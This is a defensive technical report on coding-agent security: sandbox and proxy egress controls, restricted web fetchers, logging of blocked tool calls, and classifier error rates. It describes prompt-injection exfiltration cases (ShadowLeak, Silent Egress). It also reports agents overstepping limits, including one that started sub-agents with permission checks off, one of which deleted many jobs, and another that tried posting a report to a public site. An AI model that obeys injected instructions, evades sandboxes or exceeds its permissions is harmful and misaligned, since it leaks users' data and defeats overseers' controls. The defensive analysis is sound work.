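Commands can also run outside Claude Code's sandbox. If the sandbox cannot start, Claude Code runs them without it by default. If a command fails inside the sandbox, the model may try to rerun it outside. The user normally has to approve this, but a rule that already approves the command also approves the retry. Administrators can turn off both behaviours, and a company that relies on the sandbox for security should do so.

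Docker and OpenShell put the agent inside the boundary from the start. Docker's version needs more computing power because each sandbox has its own virtual machine. It also leaves local MCP servers running on the host with the host's permissions, so an injected instruction that reaches one of those tools could send data out without passing through the sandbox's proxy.

Codex's limited mode depends on the proxy decrypting HTTPS traffic. Without decryption, the proxy can't see the HTTP method and so can't use it to tell a download from an upload. When a rule depends on the method or path, Docker blocks connections that its proxy can't inspect. Codex users who need read-only access should turn decryption on and confirm that the proxy refuses a harmless upload over HTTPS.

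*Beyond permission prompts* reports that Claude Code's permission prompts fell by 84% after sandboxing in Anthropic's internal use, but it does not explain how Anthropic made the comparison. The figure measures convenience, not security, since Anthropic did not count attacks. The harness stops asking about sandboxed commands, so prompts would fall by about as much even if the sandbox leaked. Fewer prompts may help users pay attention to the remaining ones, but the figure does not measure that effect.

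Anthropic also wrote there that sandboxing keeps even a successful prompt injection fully isolated. The Cowork leak later showed otherwise, and Anthropic warns in its newer documentation that any setup with outbound network access can still leak data the agent can read.

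## Fetching web pages on the agent's behalf

A web fetcher lets a coding agent read documentation without a general network connection. It often runs outside the agent's sandbox, as in Claude Code, or on the model provider's servers, so the sandbox proxy's rules may not apply to it. It therefore needs its own restrictions.

Fetching a web page for an agent is risky because the page may contain an attacker's instructions and the URL may contain private data. Web servers routinely log every URL that visitors request, so the site's owner receives that data even if the page doesn't exist.

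The Record's *OpenAI fixes zero-click ShadowLeak vulnerability* describes a flaw, since fixed, in ChatGPT's Deep Research, an agent that gathers information and writes reports. An email contained instructions in white text on a white background, which the recipient couldn't see. The instructions told the agent to find the recipient's name and address in the inbox and open a web address on the attacker's server. The researchers who found the flaw said that a business customer would have had almost no way to detect the leak. Deep Research runs on OpenAI's servers, so the request never crossed the customer's network, and even a strict egress proxy there could not have stopped it.

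### A restricted fetch, step by step

Suppose a bug report links to a page about a software library, and the invented company's coding agent requests that page through its fetcher. The fetcher should check the address before it contacts anything. According to Docker's *Fetch Tool*, the fetcher in the company's agent software lets the operator list either permitted or forbidden domains. A list of permitted domains reduces both risks, because the fetcher won't send data to servers outside the list or return text from them.

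Next, the fetcher looks up the site's IP address and refuses to connect if it belongs to a private network or to the fetcher's own machine. This prevents server-side request forgery (SSRF), which MDN's *Server Side Request Forgery (SSRF)* defines as a vulnerability that lets an attacker make requests from within a server. The server typically has broader access than an outsider does. OWASP (2024) notes that many servers run local services that don't require a login for requests from the same machine, and that attackers can sometimes use SSRF to obtain sign-in tokens.

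An agent makes server-side request forgery (SSRF) easier because the attacker doesn't need to contact the fetcher. A sentence in a bug report may be enough to make the model request an internal address. The response then enters the model's context, and another request could send that response outside the company.

The fetcher has to check the address it actually connects to, because a domain's owner can change where the name points between the check and the connection. Docker's fetcher therefore checks the address when it connects. OpenClaw, the open-source assistant that IBM's testers reviewed, has had two flaws in this step. *OpenClaw has incomplete IPv4 special-use SSRF blocking in web fetch guard*, an entry in the public vulnerability database OSV, reports that the check missed several ranges of non-public addresses. It rates the impact as low because an attacker could reach those addresses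 only if the machine's network could.

According to OSV's *GHSA-8mvx-p2r9-r375*, the other flaw was that OpenClaw checked one destination, but the connection could take a different route if the user had configured a proxy. The developers fixed this in version 2026.3.2. Testers should use the same proxy settings as production, because they would have missed this flaw on a machine without a proxy.

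Proxies make it harder to check the final address of a request. OpenClaw's *Web fetch* describes an optional mode in which the proxy looks up the hostname, and recommends it only if the operator controls the proxy and the proxy applies its own rules after the lookup. Docker's fetcher can't check the final address when Docker Desktop's proxy handles a request, so Docker allows only requests to its own domains through that proxy.

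The fetcher retrieves the page without the user's cookies, the small pieces of data a site uses to recognise a signed-in user. The site returns what a signed-out visitor would see, so the user's private pages stay out of the model's context and the fetch can't act on the user's accounts. The developer Simon Willison quotes a warning that when an agent works inside a signed-in browser, summarising a Reddit post could be enough to let an attacker steal money or private data.

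Docker's fetcher also supports only GET requests, so the agent can't use it to submit a form or upload a file, although it can still send data out in the URL. An operator can attach a credential for an internal documentation site. Docker advises also setting a list of permitted domains, so that no other site receives the credential.

A site may return a redirect, which tells the fetcher to load a different address. The fetcher needs to check each new address, because a permitted site could otherwise redirect it to an attacker's server or an internal machine. Docker's fetcher compares every new address with the domain list and drops any attached credentials when the host changes. OpenClaw also checks each new address and by default follows at most three redirects.

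According to Anthropic's documentation from September 2026, Claude Code's fetcher does not follow a redirect to another host. It reports the new address to the model, which has to make a second call, and the user's permission rules then apply to the new host.

Fetchers can also limit the size and type of content they accept. Docker's fetcher accepts up to 1 MB per page. OpenClaw's fetcher downloads up to 750,000 bytes by default and passes at most 20,000 characters to the model. Google's *URL context* documents a similar tool for Gemini models, with a limit of 34 MB. That tool accepts text, images and PDFs but not audio or video. Such limits mainly save money and prevent overload. They do little against injection, since a malicious instruction may be only one sentence long.

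Finally, the fetcher gives the agent the page's text or a summary. OpenClaw extracts the main content, removes text hidden from human readers by styling it recognises, and labels the rest as untrusted. Removing hidden text makes an attack easier for people to notice, but instructions in the visible text still reach the model.

In Claude Code, the main model usually sends a question about the page, and according to Anthropic, a separate model call reads the page and returns an answer. Strands Agents' *strands.vended tools.web fetch.web fetch* describes the same default in an open-source toolkit for building agents, which keeps the full page out of the main agent's context. To reach the main agent, an injected instruction then has to influence the model that reads the page and also remain in its answer.

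This reduces the inward risk without removing it, because the answer can still repeat the attacker's words. It works best if the reading model has no tools and no private data, so that fooling it achieves little. But Anthropic warns that the answer may leave out anything the main model didn't ask about, which for a coding agent could include a security notice at the top of a documentation page.

### Which addresses an agent may open

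Agent makers differ most in how they check web addresses. According to OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026), a list of trusted sites is not enough, because many legitimate sites redirect visitors elsewhere and a strict list produces so many warnings that users learn to click through them.

OpenAI instead checks whether the exact address was already public. A crawler, which explores the web as a search engine does, records public addresses without access to any user's conversations or accounts. The agent can automatically open any address the crawler has already recorded. For other addresses, the system tells the agent to try another site or shows the user a warning. An address that was already public is unlikely to contain this user's data, and the crawler would almost certainly not have recorded one that an agent had just built from a password.

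OpenAI's *Designing agents to resist prompt injection* calls this protection Safe Url and says the user can see the information that would be sent before deciding whether to proceed. The protection also covers the Atlas browser, and searches and page visits in Deep Research. OpenAI promises only to prevent quiet leaks through the address itself. The rule does not make the page trustworthy, since an attacker can publish malicious instructions at an address that the crawler has recorded.

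The fetch tool that Anthropic offers developers lets Claude open only addresses that have already appeared in the conversation, according to Anthropic's *Web fetch tool* (English documentation, June 2026). These addresses may come from the user's messages, the results of the developer's own tools, or earlier searches and fetches. Claude cannot build an address itself, which blocks the simplest kind of leak.

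Willison (2025) pointed out that this rule is weakened because user messages and tool results often contain text from strangers. He still considered the ban on addresses that Claude generates the most protective part of the rule, but thought a list of permitted domains was much stronger protection.

Anthropic's *網頁擷取工具*, a Chinese edition of the documentation from November 2026, describes a setting that partly addresses this criticism. Developers can stop any of the three sources from counting, or exclude particular tools. This matters for agents that run code, because a program can print an address that the model wrote, and the output then counts as a tool result. The default permits this, so developers have to change the setting to prevent it. The tool also refuses private addresses and any address that appears to contain a password or key, unless the developer or user supplied that credential.

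Even so, Anthropic warns in its English documentation that some risk remains when Claude handles sensitive data alongside untrusted text. It suggests turning the tool off, restricting the domains it can access or capping the number of fetches, which is unlimited by default.

The table compares these rules with those of four other fetchers.

| Fetcher | Addresses it can open by default | Main weakness |
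|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Exact addresses that an independent crawler has recorded; others lead to a warning or a different site | The choice of page can reveal a little information |
| Claude's fetch tool for developers | Addresses that have appeared in the conversation | A stranger's text can supply the address |
| Claude Code | Addresses from the user or the model, after a permission check | The model can build an address |
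| Google's URL context | Addresses in the developer's request, but not links on those pages | The request may include a stranger's text |
| Docker's fetch tool | Any public address | The model can build an address |
| OpenClaw | Any public address | The model can build an address |

OpenAI's rule is stricter than Anthropic's about links on a malicious page. Once Claude has fetched the page, the links on it count as part of the conversation, even if the attacker has only just created them. OpenAI's system would treat such links as unverified, but it also interrupts users who want a new or unlisted page.

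Neither rule stops every leak. If an agent can choose among several permitted pages, the owner of those pages can learn something from its choice. OpenAI acknowledges this, according to Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*. The security blog's author, who reported the original problem to OpenAI in 2023, suggests slowing the leak by preventing an agent from visiting the same address twice in a session. The author calls the new rule a significant improvement but warns that some development teams may not adopt it. OpenAI's macOS and iOS apps lacked an earlier version of the protection. Testers should therefore check every feature that loads an address, including images and link previews.

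Anthropic's Claude Code has a looser rule than the company's tool for developers. In the default mode for terminal sessions, a classifier reviews each fetch and the user usually sees no prompt. Anthropic warns that shell commands run outside the sandbox can still reach a site that is blocked in the fetcher.

Google's documentation is inconsistent about whether its tool contacts the site. It says that the tool first looks for a stored copy and retrieves the live page if there isn't one, but its list of limitations says that the tool does not fetch live pages. Reading a stored copy sends nothing to the site's owner, but a live fetch does, so a company should assume that live fetches happen.

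For the invented company, the best rule is probably to let the agent fetch pages only from a short list of documentation sites. A coding agent reads from fewer places than a general assistant, so the list would cause few interruptions. The company should leave out any site where a stranger can publish pages and see who visits them, and keep Anthropic's rule or a similar one for the rest.

### The Silent Egress study

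*Silent Egress* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, February 2026) describes an experiment at eBay that tested a fetcher with almost none of these restrictions. The researchers built an agent on qwen2.5:7b, a small open model that they ran on their own machine. The user always asked for a summary of a web page. The system automatically retrieved the page and put its raw text into the model's context, which already contained a secret. The page contained an instruction to send the secret to a server that the researchers controlled.

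The researchers put the instruction in four different parts of the page. The agent reached the page either directly or through redirects. Half the tests used a plain instruction, and half used a variant meant to make each outgoing request less conspicuous. The researchers ran each of the 16 resulting configurations 30 times. The table shows how many runs of each configuration sent at least one request to the attacker's server.

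| Place of the instruction | Plain, direct | Plain, redirected | Less conspicuous, direct | Less conspicuous, redirected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Title | 30 | 30 | 25 | 27 |
| Page description | 29 | 29 | 18 | 21 |
| Body | 30 | 30 | 23 | 25 |
| Link text | 30 | 30 | 25 | 21 |

In total, 423 of 480 runs (88.1%) contacted the server. The plain instruction worked in 238 of 240 runs, so its place on the page hardly mattered. Redirects made no clear difference either, with 210 successes for direct pages and 213 for redirected ones.

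In 95% of the successful runs, the agent's final answer looked harmless, so a tester who read only the answers would have missed nearly every successful attack. The paper doesn't explain how the researchers judged an answer harmless, so the exact figure is uncertain, but an agent can clearly send a secret elsewhere and then write a normal summary.

The researchers also ran 120 control tests with harmless pages, and the agent never contacted the attacker's server. They conclude that outbound traffic is a reliable sign of an attack. The controls only weakly support this, because a harmless page gave the agent no reason to contact that server and probably no way to learn its address. A company's agent contacts many servers for legitimate reasons, and the study did not test whether a monitor could tell these requests from leaks.

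#### What the numbers measure

The study's main measure, P(egress), is the share of runs in which the attacker's server received at least one request. The request did not have to contain the secret. A separate measure, Leak@k, covers that:

Leak@k = runs with sensitive data in at least one of the first k requests / all runs

Leak@1 was 96.7% for the plain instruction, so nearly every successful run leaked data in its first request. It was 26.3% for the less conspicuous variant. The agent contacted the server in 423 of the 480 runs, and the Leak@1 rates correspond to 295 runs in which the first request contained recognisable sensitive data. Some of the other 128 may have leaked data later. The paper defines a measure of how often the whole secret arrived in the less conspicuous tests but reports no results for it.

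The figures for the less conspicuous variant are also inconsistent. Lan and colleagues report a Leak@1 of 26.3% and a Leak@3 of 15.8%, but Leak@3 can't be lower under their definition, because any run with sensitive data in its first request also has it in its first three. At least one figure must be wrong, or the researchers calculated it differently, so their claim that the variant cut Leak@1 by 73% is unreliable until they explain the discrepancy.

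#### How far the success rate applies

The paper calls its success rates a lower bound because the researchers used simple instructions, and a cleverer attacker might do better. But it also describes the setup as intentionally favourable to the attacker. The secret was already in the model's context, so the agent did not have to open a private file or get past a permission check. The standing instructions described only the format for tool calls, and the fetcher did not clean up the page. These choices probably raised the success rates, so they are not a lower bound for real products.

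Lan and colleagues, who tested only one small model, argue that larger models could be even more vulnerable because they follow instructions and use tools better. The low attack success rates for Claude Opus 5 suggest the opposite, at least for models trained to resist injection. The tests differ too much for a direct comparison, but a company using a recent model should not expect a leak rate near 88%.

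### What the defence comparison tested

The researchers then compared defences using the plain instruction in the page body, without redirects. Each row covers 30 runs.

| Defence | What it does | Runs with an attempt to send data | Runs in which a request got out |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 30 | 30 |
| Stricter standing instructions | Tell the model to ignore instructions in web content | 20 | 20 |
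| Markers around page text | Label the text as untrusted data | 30 | 30 |
| Both of these | | 17 | 17 |
| Domain allowlist | Permits only four domains | 30 | 0 |
| "Redirect detection" | Blocks numeric addresses, certain domain endings and certain words in the path | 25 | 0 |
| Keyword filter | Blocks addresses containing words such as "password" or "token" | 7 | 0 |
| Entropy filter | Blocks long, random-looking values in addresses | 0 | 0 |
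| All of the above | | 0 | 0 |

The defences that relied on the model failed. Stricter instructions stopped a third of the attacks, and the markers had no effect on their own. Adding the markers to the stricter instructions reduced successful attacks from 20 to 17, a difference that could easily be chance with so few runs. OpenClaw also labels fetched text as untrusted. A stronger model may respond better to such labels, but this result is a good reason not to depend on them.

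The allowlist's perfect score shows only that its code worked, even when the model tried to send data in all 30 runs. Lan and colleagues deliberately chose an attacker's domain that was plainly outside the list, so a working allowlist had to block it every time. They did not test harder cases, such as an attacker with an account on a permitted site or a permitted site that redirects to the attacker, though they acknowledge that real attackers could use such routes.

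The comparison did not test "redirect detection" on redirects, since every page loaded directly. The path on the researchers' own server contained one of the filter's blocked words. The attacker's domain did not have a blocked ending, so the filter probably matched that word. An attacker whose path contained no blocked words might have got through.

The keyword filter's results are harder to interpret. The agent attempted to send data in only 7 of 30 runs, compared with all 30 without a defence. Lan and colleagues suggest that the model sometimes rewrote the secret in a form that the filter did not recognise, but those requests should then have passed the filter, and none did. The filter also should not have reduced the number of attempts, because it acts only after the model has requested a web address.

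The entropy filter raises the same question even more sharply, with no attempts at all. Entropy measures how unpredictable a string is:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of the string made up by each different character. The filter blocked values longer than ten characters if their entropy was above 4 bits per character. Lan and colleagues suggest that the model avoids such values when the filter is active, but they do not say that anyone told the model about the filter. The sample key printed in their paper has an entropy of about 3.8 bits per character, so the filter would have let it through. The researchers may have used another key, or the software may have failed to count blocked attempts. Without the logs, readers can't tell whether the filter worked.

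The comparison also did not measure how many legitimate requests each defence would block. The keyword filter would reject a documentation page with "token" or "auth" in its address, and a coding agent needs many such pages. A company considering a filter like this should first test it on the agent's ordinary requests.

Lan and colleagues propose a more ambitious defence but did not test it. The system would mark all text from web pages as tainted and track which tool calls it influences. If tainted text affected the address in a network request, the system could block the request or ask the user. This could catch leaks that a filter would miss. However, a language model draws on everything in its context when it writes an address, so the system might mark nearly every request as tainted. Anthropic's address rule is a much simpler version of the idea that checks where the address came from,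 not why the model chose it.

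## Recording blocked tool calls

The eBay experiment showed how hard it is to judge a control without a log of what it blocked. A company running an agent also needs such a log to notice when the agent has begun to follow a stranger's instructions. The agent may run into several controls before it finds a way out, and each logged refusal gives the company a chance to detect the problem.

### Five points of refusal

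Suppose the invented company's coding agent tries to run a script that would send a file to an outside server. The harness first checks its permission rules. A classifier, here a second model that judges proposed actions, may then review the call. If neither blocks the call, the script starts, but the operating-system sandbox can stop it from reading the file or opening a connection. The egress proxy can refuse the destination, and the receiving service can reject the request.

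| Refusal point | What it can record | What it usually can't record |
|---|---|---|
| Permission rule | Session, user, tool, arguments and the rule that matched | What the command would have done once it was running |
| Classifier | The same details, with a verdict and a reason | Anything the classifier did not receive, such as the page that prompted the action |
| Operating-system sandbox | The process and the file or address it tried to reach | The user's request and the tool call behind the process |
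| Egress proxy | Time, host, port and rule; with decryption, also method and path | The tool call behind the request |
| Receiving service | The account or key, the operation and the reason for refusal | The agent's session, or whether a person or an agent sent the request |

Sandbox refusals are the easiest to miss. The harness has already approved the command, so its log may show only a permitted call that failed. In Claude Code, for example, the refusal would probably appear as an accepted call with a general error label like "ShellError".

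A refusal by the model differs from a blocked tool call because the model declines to continue, and there may be no call to block. Anthropic's *Monitoring*, the documentation for Claude Code's logs, lists these refusals as a separate event. A company should count them separately from blocked calls, because otherwise it could mistake a more cautious model for an increase in attacks.

The log also needs to include permitted calls. Anthropic warns that when a poisoned tool result leads an agent to leak data, the leak appears in the log only as a successful, authorised request.

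### A sample record

In this invented record, the coding agent has read an outsider's bug report and then run a script that contacts an unknown server.

| Field | Value | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 9 November 2026, 14:02:31 UTC | Proxy |
| Session | Session 7C1E, sandbox 12 | Harness |
| User | The maintainer who labelled the report | Harness |
| Tool | Shell command, which started a Python program | Harness and sandbox |
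| Destination | files.example.net, port 443 | Proxy |
| Rule | Default-deny; no entry for this host | Proxy |
| Decision | Refused before the proxy opened a connection | Proxy |
| Preceding input | Bug report 4127, from an outside account | Link to the stored transcript |
| Later retry | Same host through the web fetcher, 40 seconds later; refused | Added afterwards |

No single component can fill in every row, so the company has to join several logs. Claude Code attaches one identifier to all the events that follow from a user's prompt, and another to each tool call. The proxy receives neither identifier, but if each session has its own sandbox, the company can match the proxy's entries to a session by sandbox and time.

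The company may also have to add the developer's name to the user field. When a developer signs in to Claude Code with a Claude account, each event includes their email address. When Claude Code runs on a plain API key or through another cloud provider, the event contains only installation and session identifiers.

The preceding input is usually the most informative row, but Claude Code's standard events omit file contents, so the record has to link to a copy of what the agent read.

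A retry after a blocked call is not suspicious in itself. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) explains that when the classifier blocks an action, the model receives the refusal as a tool result and is told to find a safer path rather than work around the block. After three refusals in a row or 20 in a session, the harness stops the model and asks the user, or ends the process if no user is present. A second request to the same unknown server through a different tool is a much worse sign than a switch to an approved server.

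### What current products export

OpenTelemetry is an open standard for sending logs, measurements and traces to a monitoring system. Claude Code and Codex both support it, so one server can collect events from both, but the two products use different names for the same things. Claude Code's permission events contain "accept" or "reject", while Codex's contain "approved" or "denied". A company that uses both has to convert these names to a common set before it can compare the events. Both products have this export off by default.

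#### Claude Code

Claude Code logs an event for each permission decision, with the tool, the decision and its source. The source shows whether a user chose "No", a user dismissed the prompt, or a hook (a script that the company adds to check tool calls) made the decision. All automatic decisions share the label "config", which covers project settings, personal rules, company policy, the current permission mode and cases where the permission prompt failed. The event does not indicate which of these applied, so the "rule" row in the sample record would stay empty.

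The documentation lists no separate source for the auto-mode classifier either. A company can count the classifier's refusals with a hook that, according to Anthropic, runs whenever auto mode denies a call, including when the classifier gave no verdict.

Claude Code logs a tool result only after a tool has run, so a dashboard built on tool results alone would show no refusals. Anthropic lists events for monitoring permissions, logins, hooks and MCP servers, but the list includes no refusals by the sandbox or its proxy.

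#### Codex

OpenAI's *Advanced Configuration* describes a similar event that records whether each tool decision came from the configuration or the user. In March 2026, the change *Log automated reviewer approval sources distinctly* (gabec-openai, 2026) gave approvals by Codex's automated reviewer their own label.

Codex also exports its network proxy's decisions (OpenAI, 2026). mcgrew-oai (2026), a contributor to the project, lists the main fields as scope, decision, source and reason. The reason field shows whether a rule explicitly forbids the host or the host is merely missing from the allowlist. According to the proxy's documentation, *network proxy*, other software can override a refusal when the host is missing from the allowlist, but not when a rule forbids it. The event for an overridden refusal has the decision "allow" but may still have the reason "not_allowed", so anyone counting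 blocks should filter by decision.

These proxy events appear when the proxy runs as part of managed Codex. In April, Vaughan (2026) warned in *Codex CLI Observability* that Codex sent no telemetry when it ran as an MCP server for another program.

#### OpenShell

Red Hat, which helps maintain the OpenShell sandbox, says that OpenShell groups refused connections by host, port and program, then proposes rule changes, each with a confidence score. The grouping saves reviewers from reading 200 separate entries when an agent has tried the same blocked package site 200 times.

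An agent under attack can also try the same server 200 times, so a person should find out why the agent tried to reach a host before accepting a proposal to allow it. The company should keep the individual refusals as well as the groups, because it needs the time of each refusal to match it to a session. The company should count violations logged in audit mode separately, because those requests went through.

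### Redaction and tampering

A log of refused requests can contain the secrets that the controls are meant to protect. If an agent tries to send a password in a web address and the proxy logs the full address, the log will contain the password.

Claude Code leaves prompts and tool arguments out of its log by default. That protects privacy, but the log shows only that the harness rejected a shell command, not which one. It also lists every tool from a user's own MCP servers under the same name. Even with details turned on, Claude Code cuts individual arguments at 512 characters, so part of a long script may be missing. Codex redacts prompts by default but includes a snippet of each tool's output, which may contain secrets. Claude Cowork's export includes full details automatically, according to Niemi in a guide from the software company Elastic.

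Most companies should probably turn details on and have the collecting server replace any secrets it recognises. If it replaces each secret with a keyed hash (a code computed from the secret and a private key), analysts can tell that two requests contained the same secret without being able to read it. Only a few people should have access to the original text.

An agent that runs with a user's permissions can tamper with any log the user can edit. It is safest to send events quickly to a separate server that accepts new records but does not let the sender change old ones. Claude Code sends log events every five seconds by default, so a sudden crash could still lose the last few events. Each record can also include a hash of the one before it, so that changing a record later causes a hash mismatch.

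Someone could also redirect the log or switch it off. Administrators can lock the destination of Claude Code's events, and Claude Code then removes developers' conflicting settings. Before version 2.1.217, a developer's setting could redirect some events anyway. A developer can still turn the export off unless the administrator has locked that setting too. Codex ignores telemetry settings in project folders, so a malicious repository can't use them to send the log elsewhere.

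Old logs also matter. Anthropic didn't find its January incident until August. Claude Code deletes local transcripts after 30 days by default, so a company that kept only those would have lost the January records by then.

### What a block may mean

A tool call may be blocked because of an attack, a mistake by the agent or a rule that is too strict. The refusal alone does not show which, so the analyst has to look at what came before and after it.

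An attack is likely if the blocked address first appeared in a web page or a stranger's bug report and has nothing to do with the user's task, while a mistake is more likely if the agent chose the destination itself after an ordinary failure. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a case in which an upload to an internal drive failed and Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site, which would look just like theft in a proxy's log.

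When a rule is too strict, the records show many users' agents being refused the same action during routine work. The fix is usually to add a narrow exception, such as permission to download from one package site, rather than to loosen the rules generally.

OpenAI uses Codex's logs for both purposes. When security software on an employee's computer reports that Codex did something unusual, an AI agent reads the original request, the tool calls, the approvals and any network refusals. The security team uses the agent's analysis to separate expected behaviour and harmless mistakes from real incidents. OpenAI also tracks how often the network sandbox blocks or prompts, to find rules that need adjusting. The reviewing agent will read text an attacker may have written, so a company that copies this setup should not give the agent tools that can change anything.

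Whatever the cause, the analyst should also check the calls that the controls permitted in the same session, because an attacker who was blocked at the proxy may then have succeeded somewhere else.

### How many blocks are correct

Even a good classifier can produce mostly false alarms. Claude Code's auto mode shows why, because Anthropic has published its error rates.

The classifier works in two stages. A quick filter reviews each action that the permission rules have not already settled, and errs on the side of blocking. A slower stage reconsiders only the actions the filter flagged. Both stages receive the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its tools. This keeps a persuasive agent or a malicious page from influencing the decision.

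| | Harmless actions blocked | Overeager actions missed | Invented data thefts missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample size | 10,000 | 52 | 1,000 |
| Quick filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

An overeager action, such as deleting remote branches after a vague request to clean up, goes beyond what the user authorised. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the action as dangerous but incorrectly classed it as something the user had agreed to. The 17% figure comes from only 52 actions, so the Wilson interval runs from about 9% to 30%.

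To work out how many blocks are correct, a company also needs the base rate, meaning how common overeager actions are. Anthropic did not publish one, so the figure here is invented. Suppose 100 of every 100,000 actions are overeager. The classifier catches 83 of them and misses 17. It also blocks 0.4% of the 99,900 harmless actions, or about 400. The share of correct blocks is then:

83 / (83 + 400) ≈ 17%

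It is a coincidence that this matches the miss rate. About five in six blocks are false alarms, although the classifier makes the right decision on more than 99% of all actions. The result depends heavily on the invented base rate:

| Overeager actions per 100,000 (invented) | Correct blocks | False alarms | Share of blocks that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 400 | 2% |
| 100 | 83 | 400 | 17% |
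| 1,000 | 830 | 396 | 68% |

A correctly blocked call may not be an attack, because an overeager agent is usually trying to help. The log records the 17 missed actions only as permitted calls, so reviewing the blocked calls won't reveal them.

The same arithmetic helps in judging reports from customers. Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, an article on Anthropic's site, reports that roughly 10% of session transcripts at the software company Gusto contained a denial, and calls this evidence that the classifier is "doing real work". But at a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, a session of about 26 harmless actions has a 10% chance of at least one denial:

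1 − (1 − 0.004)^26 ≈ 10%

False alarms alone could therefore explain Gusto's figure, although sessions vary in length and one mistake may make another more likely. To learn whether the classifier is useful at Gusto, someone would have to read a sample of the denials and decide which were right.

Anthropic published newer results in August 2026. A research vendor gave 1,053 paid testers a coding task and replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Their rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. In a separate exercise with Apollo Research, an AI safety company, changes to the classifier reduced its miss rate on invented attacks from 12% to 7%.

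These results favour the classifier over a tired user, but they can't be used to update the calculation above. The commands were plainly dangerous, whereas the 52 earlier cases depended on what the user had meant. Anthropic also did not publish a new rate for harmless actions with these results.

### When the log is quiet

A log with no blocked calls may mean that the agent did nothing forbidden. It may also mean that no agent ran, that the traffic took a route without controls, that the logging broke, or that someone had turned the controls off. Anthropic found that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks. Claude Code logs a change of mode, but a session that starts in this mode may never produce that log entry.

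Counting permitted calls helps rule some of these out, since a busy agent with no logged calls of any kind points to a fault. A more direct check is to schedule a harmless request that each control should refuse. If the refusal doesn't reach the monitoring system within a minute or so, someone should investigate. IBM's testers found that agent products did not always log tool results. Two failures at Anthropic show that logs can go missing even at a company that studies these risks closely.

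#### The virtual machine that hid the agent

Many companies install endpoint detection and response (EDR) software on employees' computers to watch running programs and flag suspicious behavior. When Anthropic offered Claude Cowork to large companies, their security teams asked why their EDR software couldn't see inside it.

Cowork ran code in a virtual machine, and the isolation that contained the agent also kept out the EDR software, so the virtual machine looked like a single program from the outside. Anthropic responded by letting administrators retrieve Cowork's event logs afterwards, but acknowledges that this is not live monitoring. The exported events include each permission decision and its source.

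The delay matters because a log read the next morning can't stop a theft. For its cyber evaluations, Anthropic later built a classifier that blocks an attempted escape before the tool call runs, ends the task and alerts a person. A company that builds its own virtual machines can put monitoring software inside them and send the outer proxy's refusals straight to its alarm system.

#### The setting that disabled a control and its log

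Anthropic's Risk Report of August 2026 disclosed the other failure. From May 2025 to April 2026, classifiers meant to stop models from helping with biological weapons blocked nothing in traffic from outside contractors who rated the models' answers. A summary on the security blog rud.is, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), puts this traffic at about 133 million exchanges from 50,000 people. These classifiers check conversations, not tool calls, but the same design mistake could hide blocked tool calls.

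A single setting, which Anthropic had meant for internal use, switched off both the blocking and the logging, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). Exchanges that the classifiers would have flagged left no record, so nobody reviewed them.

The absence of flags suggested a fault, because even a classifier that wrongly flagged only one exchange in a million would have produced about 133 flags over that period. An alarm for any week without flags might have revealed the fault within days. Separate settings for the control and its log would also have helped, as would a permanent record of every change to either.

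Anthropic could still investigate because it had kept transcripts independently of the classifiers' log. It ran a newer model over them, and the model flagged 62 that were not part of authorised testing. Anthropic found no evidence of concerning misuse.

In another incident from the same Risk Report, according to rud.is, an Anthropic employee whose AI use was not logged gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster. The agent started other agents with permission checks turned off, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Staff discovered the agents only because the jobs had disappeared. Anthropic believes that the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but it has no log to confirm this.

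## Checking what the outbound controls miss

Outbound controls can miss a leak in three ways. The traffic may take a route that avoids the control, it may go to a permitted destination that an attacker has found a way to use, or the control may have a flaw. A test for one of these can overlook the others. For example, an assessor who confirms that the proxy blocks connections to an unknown server may still miss a tool that never uses the proxy.

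### Routes around the control

GitHub's Copilot cloud agent writes code inside GitHub Actions, the company's build service, behind a firewall with an allowlist. According to GitHub's documentation from August 2026, the firewall covers only processes that the agent starts through its shell tool, so it doesn't apply to MCP servers or to programs started by a repository's setup steps. It also has no effect outside the GitHub Actions environment, and GitHub warns that sophisticated attacks may bypass it even there.

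The gap for MCP servers matters in practice. StepSecurity, which sells monitoring for build systems, recorded which process made each connection during one Copilot run. At the start, a process setting up an MCP server downloaded ten packages from the public npm registry. The downloads look harmless, and GitHub's standard allowlist includes package registries, but a malicious package among the ten could have run in a process that the firewall doesn't cover.

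When the firewall blocks a request, GitHub adds a warning to the agent's pull request (its proposed code change) with the blocked address and the command responsible. The warning helps reviewers, but its absence shows only that the firewall blocked no requests from the processes it covers. Outsiders can also read the warning on a public repository, so the company should check whether it includes the full web address, which might contain the data the agent tried to send.

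Docker takes a different approach in an experimental version of its sandboxes. According to its March 2026 documentation, all HTTP and HTTPS traffic must go through a filtering proxy, and the sandbox blocks other TCP and UDP connections. The table compares the two products as of those dates.

| | GitHub's firewall, August 2026 | Docker's network policies, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Commands the agent runs | Covered | Covered |
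| MCP servers and setup programs | Not covered | Covered only inside the sandbox |
| Protocols other than HTTP and HTTPS | Not specified | Blocked |
| What a rule can specify | Domain or URL path | Host, port or range of addresses |
| Subdomains of a listed domain | Included | Excluded unless listed separately |

Outbound controls with good coverage can still have loose rules. By default, Docker's experimental version permitted every public site. Its documentation called this "allowlist mode" and used "denylist mode" for what most security teams would call an allowlist. An assessor who saw only the mode's name could have concluded that the sandbox was locked down when it was almost completely open.

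#### Finding the uncovered routes

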